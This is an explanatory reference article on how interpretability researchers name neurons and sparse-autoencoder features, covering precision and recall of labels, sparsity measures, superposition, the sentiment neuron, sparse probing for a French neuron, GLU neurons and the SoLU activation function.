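# Legible features in neural networks: how people name what a unit detects

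## What makes a unit nameable

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, have found that some of these numbers track something a person can recognise. For example, one number rises when the text is in Arabic script and stays near zero otherwise, and another rises at curved edges in a picture. A name such as "the Arabic-script unit" is accurate only if the number also fits the name on inputs that nobody looked at while choosing it. People naturally treat the name as a fact about the network before checking this.

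A *unit* is any single number inside a network that an observer can read for each input. Some units are *neurons*, which are part of the trained network itself. Others are *features*, which a researcher finds after training with a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. A feature usually corresponds to a direction spread over many neurons. A unit's *activation* is its value on a given input, and the unit *fires* when its activation is above zero, or above a threshold the researcher states. Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a unit has one activation for each token. The *firing context* is the text or image around the place where the unit fires. A unit's *label* is the name or short description someone gives it.

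To name a unit, a researcher usually runs a large dataset through the network, records the unit's activation throughout, and reads the inputs with the highest values, called the *top activating examples*. Any property they share becomes the first guess. The researcher then collects or writes new inputs, some with the property and some that lack it but are otherwise similar, and checks whether the unit fires on the first group but not the second. People skip this check more often than they should. It is the most important step, because someone looking for a pattern will find one in almost any short list of examples.

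In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues turned the last step into an experiment. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes how a participant sees the nine images that excite a neuron most and the nine that excite it least, then picks which of two new images also excites it strongly. The neuron's score is the share of participants who pick correctly, so guessing would give 50%. Participants don't have to put the property the images share into words. A good score applies only to the kind of image tested. When Klindt and colleagues gave a computer model the same test with images that produced less extreme responses in the neurons, its accuracy fell.

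### Specificity and sensitivity

A label can be wrong in two ways, which must be measured separately. Suppose a text of 1,000,000 tokens contains 1,000 in Arabic script, and a unit labeled "Arabic script" fires on 900 tokens, 810 of which are Arabic. The unit fires on 90 tokens that don't fit the label and misses 190 that do.

| | In the context | Outside the context | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
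| Unit fires | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Unit is silent | 190 | 998,910 | 999,100 |
| All tokens | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

*Specificity*, which statisticians call precision, is the share of the unit's firings in which the named context is present. Here it is 810 out of 900, or 90%. *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of the context's occurrences on which the unit fires, here 810 out of 1,000, or 81%. An observer who sees this unit fire can be fairly confident that the token is Arabic, but the unit failed to fire on 190 Arabic tokens.

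In medicine, "specificity" has another meaning, the true negative rate, which is the share of cases without the condition that the test correctly marks as negative. Here that is 998,910 out of 999,000, or 99.99%, but this high score is almost no evidence that the unit detects Arabic. A unit that fired on 900 tokens, none of them Arabic, would still score 99.91%. When a context is rare, nearly every token lies outside it, so any unit that seldom fires will score well on this measure, whatever it responds to.

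Computing either number requires knowing which tokens are in the context. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses artificial data whose true features are known in advance. It can therefore treat each unit as a yes-or-no classifier for its best-matching true feature and compute precision and recall directly, counting any activation above zero as a firing. Real text doesn't come with these labels. A short program can check the characters for Arabic script, but a person or another model has to judge whether text is sarcastic, and any errors in that judgement affect the unit's score.

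The two numbers also depend on both the unit and its label, so changing the label changes them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Two other features respond to apostrophes in particular words, one in words like "I'll" and "we'll" and the other in "don't" and "won't". With the label "apostrophe", the first feature is specific but not fully sensitive. A narrower label that covered only the apostrophes it fires on would raise its sensitivity.

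### Sparsity, and why rare firing helps

*Sparsity* has two senses, and writers often don't say which they mean. It can be how rarely one unit fires across inputs, or how few units fire on one input. Neuroscientists call these lifetime and population sparseness, respectively. *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system*, for example, uses the first term for one cell's responses across many odours and the second for many cells' responses to one odour. The simplest measures are the share of inputs on which a unit fires and the number of units that fire on an input, which the sparse autoencoder literature calls L0.

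Sparseness can mean that each unit fires on few inputs or that few units fire on each input, and a code can have one kind without the other. Take 100 units and 100 inputs. If every unit fires only on the same single input, each unit is very sparse over inputs, but all 100 fire at once on that input. If instead one unit fires on every input and the other 99 never fire, each input has just one unit firing, but that unit is not sparse over inputs at all. Both arrangements contain 100 firings. Real codes can show a milder version of this mismatch. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* calls the two kinds of sparseness "surprisingly poorly correlated" for some coding schemes. Naming mostly concerns sparseness over inputs, because a person names one unit at a time.

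A plain count treats a faint activation the same as a strong one. Neuroscientists often prefer a measure from Treves and Rolls, which for one unit over many inputs is

(mean activation)² ÷ (mean of squared activation).

A unit that is 1 on one token in 100 and 0 on the rest has a mean activation of 0.01, and the square of that mean is 0.0001. Its squared activations also average 0.01, so the measure is 0.0001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.01. For a unit with only two values, zero and one other, the measure is the share of inputs on which it fires. When activations are graded, the measure gives the strong ones more weight. If the unit in this example also took the value 0.1 on ten of the other 99 tokens, it would fire on 11% of tokens, but the measure would rise only to about 0.036. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* lists as advantages that the measure works for both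 on-off and graded units and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

A low value means sparse here. Some papers, such as *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, report one minus the ratio, so a high value means sparse. The unit above scores 0.01 on one scale and 0.99 on the other, so a "sparseness of 0.9" is ambiguous without the formula.

Units that fire rarely are easier to name because there is less to read. A person can look through a good part of 900 firing contexts and easily contrast them with the other 999,100 tokens. A unit that fires on half of the million tokens cannot have a specificity above 0.2% for a context that occurs 1,000 times, because even if it fires on all 1,000 occurrences, it also fires on 499,000 other tokens. Any true label for such a unit has to describe something very common.

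Experiments with word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words in older language software, give some support to the idea that sparsity makes a dimension easier to interpret. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews tests in which people saw several words that scored high on one dimension and one that did not, and had to pick out the odd one. In a 2015 study by Faruqui and colleagues, people succeeded 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with a sparse version. Murphy and colleagues had found a larger gap in 2012, 46% against 92%. But their sparse method also forbade negative values, which may itself make a dimension easier to interpret, so sparsity probably does not explain the whole gap.

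Rare firing alone does not make a unit nameable. A unit that fired on exactly 900 tokens picked at random from the million would be as sparse as the Arabic-script unit, but it would have no name, because its firing contexts would have nothing in common. Real features can show a less extreme version of this problem. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features from Pythia-70M, a small language model, and identified a group that typically fired on only 0.8 to 1.0% of tokens. The tokens involved had a median entropy of about 8 bits, roughly the spread of an even choice among 250 different tokens. These features may still be meaningful, since a feature for legal prose would also fire on many different words, but neither the low firing rate alone nor a list of the tokens could have supplied a name.

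Brain recordings have the same problem, with far fewer test inputs. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) reviews cells in epilepsy patients that respond on average to 1 to 3% of the pictures shown. The best known fired for seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and for none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and landmarks. A typical session uses only about 100 pictures, so a cell that seems to have one trigger may have others that nobody showed. Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that each cell helps encode 50 to 150 people or objects, which they regard as an upper bound. Some cells fired for two things, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa. The label "famous towers" would cover both, but researchers would have to show pictures of more towers to test it.

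Extremely rare features are also difficult to name because there are few examples of them firing. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) excluded every feature that fired on fewer than 15 texts in 2 million tokens.

### On, off and in between

*Decisiveness* is how clearly a unit's activations separate into on and off, with little in between. The term is this reference's own, as the literature has no settled one. Suppose two units are each above zero on 900 tokens. The first has a value of 8 or more on all of them. The second goes above 5 on only thirty, and the rest of its activations trail off towards zero. Measuring the second unit's specificity requires choosing a threshold, and a different threshold may give a very different answer. That choice matters for real features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), whose results on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet date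 from 2024, reports that features became less specific as their activation weakened.

A unit that gives no clear yes or no may still be informative if its response is read as a matter of degree. The vision scientist Horace Barlow took roughly this view of neurons in the brain. His *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) sets out five "dogmas" on how the firing of single neurons relates to what a person perceives. The last holds that a high firing rate corresponds to high certainty that the neuron's "trigger feature" is present. Another holds that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible, which is sparsity over units. A third comes close to saying that neurons are nameable, since it holds that each high-level neuron corresponds to a pattern of events about as complex as the events a word stands for. Sejnowski's *Horace Barlow* (2021)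 explains that Barlow argued against "pontifical" cells, one per object, and for groups of "cardinal cells", each standing for some combination of the object's features. Barlow also questioned other researchers' labels. Lettvin and colleagues had reported in 1959 that the frog's retina contains five classes of cell, each responding to a different pattern. In 1964 Barlow, Hill and Levick agreed with much of this but wrote that "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units" (quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists*, 2014).

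In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, showed that a demand for sparsity can produce recognisable units without anyone specifying them. They described each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basic patterns, and had a program adjust the patterns to minimise

(squared error of the rebuilt patch) + λ × (sum of S(weight ÷ σ) over all patterns),

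where λ sets how much sparsity counts, σ is a scaling constant and S is a penalty such as log(1 + x²). This penalty favours few large weights over many middling ones. With σ at 1, two weights of 1 cost 2 × log 2, about 1.39, while a single weight of √2, which has the same total square, costs log 3, about 1.10. Trained on patches from ten photographs of natural scenery, nearly all of the 192 patterns came to resemble short edges at a particular place, angle and scale, much like the preferred stimuli of simple cells in the visual cortex. Principal components, a standard method without the sparsity demand, gave patterns that mostly looked like no known cell. The resemblance does not prove that the brain optimises the same quantity, and Olshausen and Field left other properties of simple cells, such as their preference for a direction of motion, unexplained.

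### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons in artificial networks can't be given a single name because they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. These neurons are called *polysemantic*. A unit that responds to one kind of input is called *monosemantic*, although researchers disagree about how strictly to apply that word. AISafety.info, a site with introductory articles on AI safety, describes a neuron in an image network that fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to the site, researchers who tested for a property shared by cats and cars found that the neuron responded only to cats and cars. If it detected sleekness, for example, it should also have fired on other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets.

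The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. "Feature" here has an older and wider sense, a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not anyone has found a unit for it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. In one experiment, a network had to store five features in two dimensions and then recover them, and its final step turned negative values into zero. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent on 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent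 on 90% of inputs, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1 and the rest are absent, a reading along either neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, a false signal that Elhage and colleagues call interference. Readings along the two farther directions are −0.81, and the final step removes them. A threshold can also filter out the 0.31, provided that several features are not present together. If each feature is present on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, then when one is present, at least one other is too about 34% of the time. If each is present on 1% of inputs, the figure is 4%. Sparse features can therefore share space with little harm from interference.

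The pentagon also shows where polysemantic neurons come from. If the two dimensions are two neurons and one corner lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron takes a positive value for three of the five features, even though they are unrelated. Larger spaces have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the expected proportions as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

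It is less certain how far this carries over to full-sized networks. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In 2023, Klindt and colleagues found directions in an image network for which the most strongly activating images looked more alike than those for single neurons. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that some features seem to need a more complicated shape than a single direction.

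If the superposition hypothesis is even roughly right, it makes neurons harder to name. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. The features that would be easiest to name, because they fire rarely, are then the most likely to be spread across neurons that also respond to other things. Researchers try to undo this mixing with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features at a time. This gives them a longer list of units to name in place of the neurons, and they hope each unit will respond to one kind of input.

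## Quotation marks, sentiment and French: single neurons with obvious names

Some neurons respond to one thing so clearly that a researcher can name them without a sparse autoencoder. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found several in small language models that read text one character at a time and predict the next. They trained some of the models on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and others on the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million).

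### Cells that track quotation marks and line length

The readable neurons were in a type of network called an LSTM, short for "long short-term memory". An LSTM contains memory cells, each of which holds one number and updates it at every character:

new value = (forget gate × old value) + (input gate × candidate value).

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes for each character, and the candidate is a number between −1 and 1. The cell keeps its old value when the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, and replaces it with the candidate when the forget gate is 0 and the input gate is 1. A third gate, the output gate, sets how much of the cell's value reaches the rest of the network.

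Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character in passages of text by the value of one cell. One cell was on inside quotation marks and off outside them. In the kernel code, other cells came on inside the parentheses after an "if", or inside comments and strings. Coloured text is more informative than a list of top activating examples because it also shows where the cell is off. But Karpathy and colleagues showed only a handful of chosen passages and did not count how often the quotation cell was wrong, so its specificity and sensitivity are unknown.

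Some cells had equally obvious names but took a range of values instead of being on or off. A line-length cell started high at the beginning of each line and fell a little with every character until the next newline. Another cell's value rose as the code became more deeply indented. Each name describes a quantity, so no threshold is needed.

The quotation cell also stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, longer than training could directly teach it to track, because corrections for a bad prediction reached back at most 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues guess that such cells first develop on short quotations and then generalise to longer ones.

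A comparison with a simpler model gives indirect evidence that the networks use this kind of information. The simpler model predicted each character from the previous 20. The version of *War and Peace* used in the comparison has a line break about every 70 characters, and the LSTM was distinctly better at predicting these breaks. It was also better at predicting the closing brace of a block of kernel code. This advantage grew until the opening brace was about 60 characters back, then slowly shrank. The line-length cell looks well suited to predicting line breaks, but nobody switched it off to see whether those predictions got worse.

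Most cells in these networks had no obvious name. Karpathy informally estimated at the time that about 5% of cells did something interesting and interpretable. That figure is one person's impression from looking at coloured text, and it probably leaves out cells that track something real but hard to spot by eye.

Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate was nearly shut (below 0.1, which they called left-saturated) or nearly fully open (above 0.9, or right-saturated). In a three-layer LSTM, gates in the second and third layers were often at one extreme or the other, while first-layer gates spent far more time in between. The researchers saw this difference in all their models and could not explain it. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, which lets a cell keep its value, and none was almost always below 0.1.

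However, the 0.9 threshold is lenient. If a cell's forget gate stays at 0.9 and nothing new comes in, only 12% of the value is left after 20 characters. To keep half of it over a 230-character quotation, the gate would have to stay at about 0.997, unless the network kept adding to the value. Gates that are nearly fully open or closed also don't guarantee that the cell itself switches between clear on and off states. If the forget gate is always near 1, the cell adds up whatever arrives, and the total can take any value.

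### The sentiment neuron

Two years later, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) described what became the best-known neuron of this kind. The network, built at OpenAI, was a variant of the LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. It read text one byte at a time, which for plain English text means one character. It was trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes, and one pass through them took roughly a month. It was trained only to predict the next byte, without labels showing which reviews were positive.

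Radford and colleagues then tested whether the network's internal values were useful for judging sentiment. For each text, they recorded the values of all 4,096 units after the last byte and trained a simple classifier, a weighted sum followed by a threshold, to separate positive from negative. With few labelled examples, the classifier did better when they added a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, which suggested that most units were irrelevant to the task. One unit stood out for how much it contributed to the classification.

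They tested this unit on IMDB film reviews. A histogram of its final values had two clearly separated peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on this one number classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096 units. The single unit also beat a strong earlier method trained on labelled reviews, which scored 91.87%, though the best result at the time was 94.09%.

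This unit takes a strongly positive or strongly negative value on most reviews, so it isn't sparse. It fits badly with the idea of a unit that either fires or stays silent, because a low value is as informative as a high one. The test allowed only two answers, so it couldn't show how the unit responds to text that expresses no opinion, such as a train timetable.

Radford and colleagues also changed the unit's value, which Karpathy and colleagues had not tried with their cells. They held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. At 1 the reviews were positive, and several recommended the product. At −1 all of them contained complaints, although some also had positive sentences, and one started by calling the product a great little item. Radford and colleagues suggest that this reflects the training text, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.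 The experiment shows that the unit influences what the network writes as well as tracking sentiment.

It is unclear why sentiment ended up in one unit. Radford and colleagues point out that knowing whether a review is positive helps a great deal in predicting its next words, which would explain why the network tracks sentiment, but not why it does so in a single unit. They suggest that the gates of an LSTM may play a part, because each gate acts on one cell at a time and may therefore lead cells to specialize.

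The network was less useful outside short product and film reviews. OpenAI's post on the same work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, reports weaker results on long documents and on text unlike reviews. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, the classifier using all 4,096 units reached 95.22%, compared with 95.64% for one that only counted words and short phrases. Radford and colleagues thought the network's final values mostly reflected the last few sentences of a long review.

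### Whether the information is anywhere else

The small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% shows that the other 4,095 units add little to a classifier that already uses the one unit. Radford and colleagues took it as a sign that almost all the network's information about sentiment was in that unit, but the others could still contain much of the same information, because duplicate information would barely improve the classifier.

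Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by removing the sentiment neuron. Without it, the classifier was only marginally worse at detecting sentiment, and in some cases it may have been better. The same classifier also did better with 100 randomly chosen neurons than with the sentiment neuron.

Units that are too weak to name individually can together match the sentiment neuron. Suppose each of 100 units correlates very slightly with sentiment, so that a threshold on any one of them classifies 55.7% of reviews correctly. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a threshold on their sum classifies about 92.3% correctly, the same as the sentiment neuron. Summing makes the signal 100 times larger but the noise only 10 times larger. In a real network the errors will not be fully independent, so each unit's correlation would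 have to be somewhat stronger. Even so, someone inspecting the units one at a time would probably dismiss them all.

This is consistent with the experiment with generated reviews. Removing a neuron from a classifier, unlike switching it off inside the network, leaves its effects on the other units in place. In an LSTM, each unit's next value depends on the values of all the others, so the sentiment neuron can affect the others hundreds of times over the course of a review. Some of the sentiment information in the random neurons may have come from it. The sentiment neuron can therefore strongly affect the text the network writes even though other units also contain the information.

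Donnelly and Roegiest also used adversarial examples, texts written to mislead the classifier, and found that the network's final values were especially sensitive to the end of the text. This supports the earlier suspicion about long reviews. It also affects the label, because a histogram made only from values at the end of each review can't separate the sentiment of the whole review from the sentiment of its last few sentences. The two usually agree in short reviews.

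### Searching for a French neuron

Karpathy and colleagues looked at cells and then named them. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead started with a property, such as "this text is in French", and searched for the neuron that matched it best. They did this for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These models are transformers, the design behind most recent language models, and pass each token through a stack of layers.

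Their method, *sparse probing*, trains a classifier that may use at most *k* neurons. For French it works as follows.

1. Collect passages in several languages, here from the proceedings of the European Parliament, and mark which are French.
2. Run the passages through the model, and for each neuron in a layer take the average activation over each passage.
3. Keep the neurons whose averages differ most between French and other passages.
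4. Train a classifier on these neurons, discard the ones with the smallest weights, and train again. Repeat until only *k* remain.
5. Test the final classifier on passages that played no part in the training.

When *k* is small, Gurnee and colleagues could also use an exact search in place of step 4, one that provably finds the best set among the neurons kept. With *k* = 1 the result is a single neuron and a threshold. Their main score is F1, which combines specificity and sensitivity:

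F1 = 2 × specificity × sensitivity ÷ (specificity + sensitivity).

The imaginary Arabic-script unit with 90% specificity and 81% sensitivity would have an F1 of about 0.85. A high F1 requires both numbers to be high, but when the fit is poor, the separate numbers are more informative. If specificity is high but sensitivity is low, as with the apostrophe feature, the unit probably needs a narrower label, such as French nouns. Low specificity with high sensitivity probably means that the label should be broader or that the unit has several unrelated triggers.

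A neuron that fires only on French nouns would also have a high average activation on French passages, so Gurnee and colleagues recorded the chosen neuron's activation on every token and compared the values inside and outside French text. They found that the neuron was active on French tokens generally and almost only on them. The exceptions were French names and other tokens strongly associated with France, which also activated it in non-French text. These are false alarms if the label is "French text", but not if it is "French text or things to do with France".

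A neuron can also have a high F1 and a wrong label. One neuron scored above 0.95 as a detector of the titles of scientific papers, but less than half of its firings were on paper titles and the rest were on section titles. The error comes from how researchers choose the tokens that lack the property. For example, a text might have 1,000 tokens in paper titles and 75,000 other tokens, 1,500 of which are in section titles. A neuron might fire only on these two kinds of title. If the test set contains all 1,000 paper-title tokens but only 1,000 of the others, picked at random, it will include about 20 from section titles. Specificity is then 1,000 out of 1,020 firings, or 98%, and F1 is 0.99. On the whole text, specificity is 1,000 out of 2,500, or 40%.

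Other names needed changing too. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that fire on the names of athletes in particular sports and found several apparent matches. When they computed each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most responded to anything about the sport, and the "hockey player" neuron seemed to be about Canada.

The researchers ablated the French neuron, setting its activation to zero on every token, and measured the change in the model's loss, which rises as its next-token predictions get worse. In the 70-million-parameter model, loss on French passages rose by 8% on average, while loss on other text barely changed. Ablating a neuron chosen in the same way in the 6.9-billion-parameter model made only a 0.2% difference. The smaller model has about 12,000 neurons of this kind and the larger about 524,000, so one neuron is a 44 times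 smaller part of the larger model. Its effect was 40 times smaller, but the similarity between these ratios may be a coincidence, since these are only two models.

Larger models may divide a job among several neurons. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give an example from Gurnee and colleagues. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one could have separate neurons for acronyms, for constants in Python code and for people shouting online. A search of the large model for a "capital letters" neuron would get a worse score, even though each of these specialized neurons might be easier to describe exactly. As models grew, programming languages became easier to detect from a few neurons, while the detection of parts of speech changed little.

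### Which layers have them

The French neuron is one of what Gurnee and colleagues call context neurons, which mark the kind of text a token is in. They found others for programming languages and for US patent documents, mostly in the middle layers. One fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Making this distinction may be part of such neurons' function, since "return" is followed by different code in different languages.

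In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound expressions, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. They tested each candidate against pairs that shared only one of the words, and many neurons seemed to detect their expression almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One of them, in the second layer of the smallest model, responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Of its top 20 examples in 10 billion tokens, 16 showed the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a name based only on those examples would have been badly incomplete.

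Several of these neurons together can still identify the phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three in one layer that all fire on "social security" but otherwise respond to mostly different things. Each may fire more strongly on some other phrase, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost completely from every other phrase they examined, because only that phrase strongly activated all three. They believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a full language model.

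Phrases suit this arrangement because only one two-token phrase can end at any given token. "Social security" and "prime factors" can't end in the same place, so the interference that Elhage and colleagues described in their toy models does less harm. A context such as French is present on every token of a passage, alongside other features, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that avoiding interference then justifies using a whole neuron. They also found large input weights and strongly negative biases in roughly the first quarter of the layers, a pattern that also appears in toy models with superposition. A negative bias works like a threshold, keeping a neuron near zero unless its input is strong. The pattern is indirect evidence of superposition, but it agrees with the results for phrase neurons.

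Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have proved that even the French neuron responds to only one thing. A second trigger could be too rare to show up in random samples or averages. To look for one, they recommend examining the neuron's strongest activations in collections of text that should contain hardly any French.

### How common such neurons are

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of neurons in current language models that a person could name. Sparse probing can't provide one because it starts from a list of properties and looks for neurons that match them. It can find a neuron that detects French, but it leaves nearly all the other neurons unexamined. Gurnee and colleagues tested a little over 100 properties in models with up to about 524,000 neurons. Karpathy's 5% came from looking at neurons directly, but in small networks of an older type.

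Neurons in many current models are also harder to read in one specific way. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, describe a tool for the kind of neuron in models such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo. Each of these neurons computes two numbers from its input, a gate value and an "in" value, and combines them. In Llama and OLMo the activation is

Swish(gate) × in, where Swish(x) = x ÷ (1 + e^−x).

Swish is close to x when x is large and slightly negative when x is negative, no lower than about −0.28. The gate and the "in" value can each be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. A positive activation can come from two positive values or two negative ones, and the inputs that produce these two cases may have nothing in common.

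Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded the strongest examples for each combination of positive and negative gate and "in" values. They examined one neuron in the last layer whose output raises the probability of the word "again". Its gate value was positive and its "in" value negative on 67.7% of tokens, and the strongest of these examples usually came just before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". They found no obvious pattern when the gate was negative and the "in" value positive, or when both were positive. Both values were negative on 17.34% of tokens. The strongest of these examples were easy to interpret because "again" was often the next word, or at least a plausible one, as after "once".

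A list of the neuron's largest positive activations would not have shown this. With a gate of 3 and an "in" value of 2, the activation is about 5.7, but with values of −1 and −2 it is about 0.5, so cases where both values are positive fill the top of the list. Someone using the usual method would have seen unrelated examples and probably marked the neuron as unreadable. Gerstner and Schütze show only a few selected neurons in this detail, so it is not known how many others have a readable pattern that a standard list does not show.

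## SoLU: a network built so that fewer neurons fire at once

The "again" neuron that Gerstner and Schütze examined was hard to read partly because of its activation function, the formula that computes its activation. Researchers who train their own network can choose this function. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons easier to name. It lets a few strongly active neurons in a layer suppress the rest.

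### How the neurons compete

Each neuron in an ordinary transformer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, x, and applies the activation function to it. A common choice, GeLU, is approximately x × sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with x. A neuron's activation then depends only on its own x. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which depends on the sums of all the neurons in the layer:

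SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = e^xᵢ ÷ (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + … + e^xₙ).

The softmax values add up to 1 across the layer, so when one neuron's value rises, the total for the others falls. In a layer of four neurons with sums (4, 1, 4, 1), the softmax is about 0.476 for each strong neuron and 0.024 for each weak one. Multiplying each sum by its softmax value gives activations of about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). The strong neurons' sums were 4 times as large as the weak ones', but their activations are about 80 times as large. If the sums are (1, 1, 1, 1), each neuron has a softmax value of 0.25 and an activation of 0.25.

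SoLU favors putting each feature on its own neuron. For example, a network could represent a feature on one neuron as (4, 0, 0, 0) or spread it over four as (2, 2, 2, 2). Both vectors have a length of 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 95% of the length, and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which keeps only 25%. Superposition relies on spreading features over several neurons, so SoLU should discourage it.

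### Layer normalisation and the return of weak activations

With SoLU alone, networks predicted text only about as well as ordinary networks 30 to 50% smaller, and performance dropped more in larger networks. Superposition would explain this, because a network that can't spread its features over shared neurons can represent fewer of them.

Elhage and colleagues removed the performance loss by adding layer normalisation after SoLU. This step subtracts the layer's mean activation from each neuron's activation and divides the result by the standard deviation. SoLU networks of 10 million to 50 billion parameters then performed about as well as ordinary networks whose size was within about 5% of theirs. Training was less than 1% slower. On seven standard tests, the SoLU networks did about as well overall, though they seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions.

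The researchers added the step to correct the scale of the activations, but came to believe that it also restores some of what SoLU suppresses. The table shows how this can happen with four neurons. The first row has a feature with its own neuron, the second has a weaker feature spread over two other neurons, and the third has both features together.

| Sums | After SoLU | After layer normalisation |
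|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.37, 0.37, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| (4, 1, 1, 0) | (3.58, 0.04, 0.04, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60) |

After SoLU, the spread-out feature's activations are only a tenth as large as the single neuron's. When the spread-out feature is active alone, layer normalisation widens the gap between its two neurons and the silent ones from 0.37 to 2, which later layers can read easily. When the strong neuron is also active, that gap is only 0.03. Elhage and colleagues suspected that real SoLU networks contain both kinds of feature, and that spread-out features matter mostly when no single-neuron feature is present to dominate them.

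If so, someone who looks only at the activations before layer normalisation sees neurons that are easy to interpret but misses features that the network depends on. Elhage and colleagues took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, because the network improved once it could again use features spread across many neurons.

### What the raters saw

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to name, the researchers themselves rated neurons. For each neuron, a rater typically saw 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, in which the neuron fired strongly. Red shading marked the tokens where it fired, and the shade showed how strongly. The rater had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The rule could be the word "apple", for example, or any phrase relating to music.

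At each of five network sizes, the raters judged 60 random neurons from a SoLU network and 60 from an ordinary one. They saw the neurons in random order, without knowing which network each came from. The activations were taken before layer normalisation.

The raters judged about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable in the networks with 1, 16, 24 and 40 layers, compared with about 35% of ordinary neurons. In the 64-layer network, they judged 42% of SoLU neurons and 33% of ordinary neurons interpretable. They rated only 60 neurons from each network, so this is a difference of about 25 neurons to 20, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the gain shrank. They suggested that neurons in larger networks might represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater can't recognise in two minutes.

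The researchers also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer network with the extra layer normalisation but no SoLU. This network's score fell about halfway between those of the other two 16-layer networks, so SoLU may account for only part of the improvement.

The 80% question is a rough test of specificity, limited to strong activations. It hardly tests sensitivity, because raters saw only snippets in which the neuron fired. A neuron that fired on only a tenth of all phrases about music could still be judged a music neuron. Each of the three raters marked about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable, but they disagreed about ordinary neurons. One marked about 20% of them as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40%. The stricter rater seemed less willing to ignore weak activations.

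One of the researchers then examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about 1,000 examples from across its range of activations, some measured before layer normalisation and some after. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to the label after layer normalisation. The result is only suggestive because he knew which measurement each example came from, but hidden features spread across neurons would produce this pattern.

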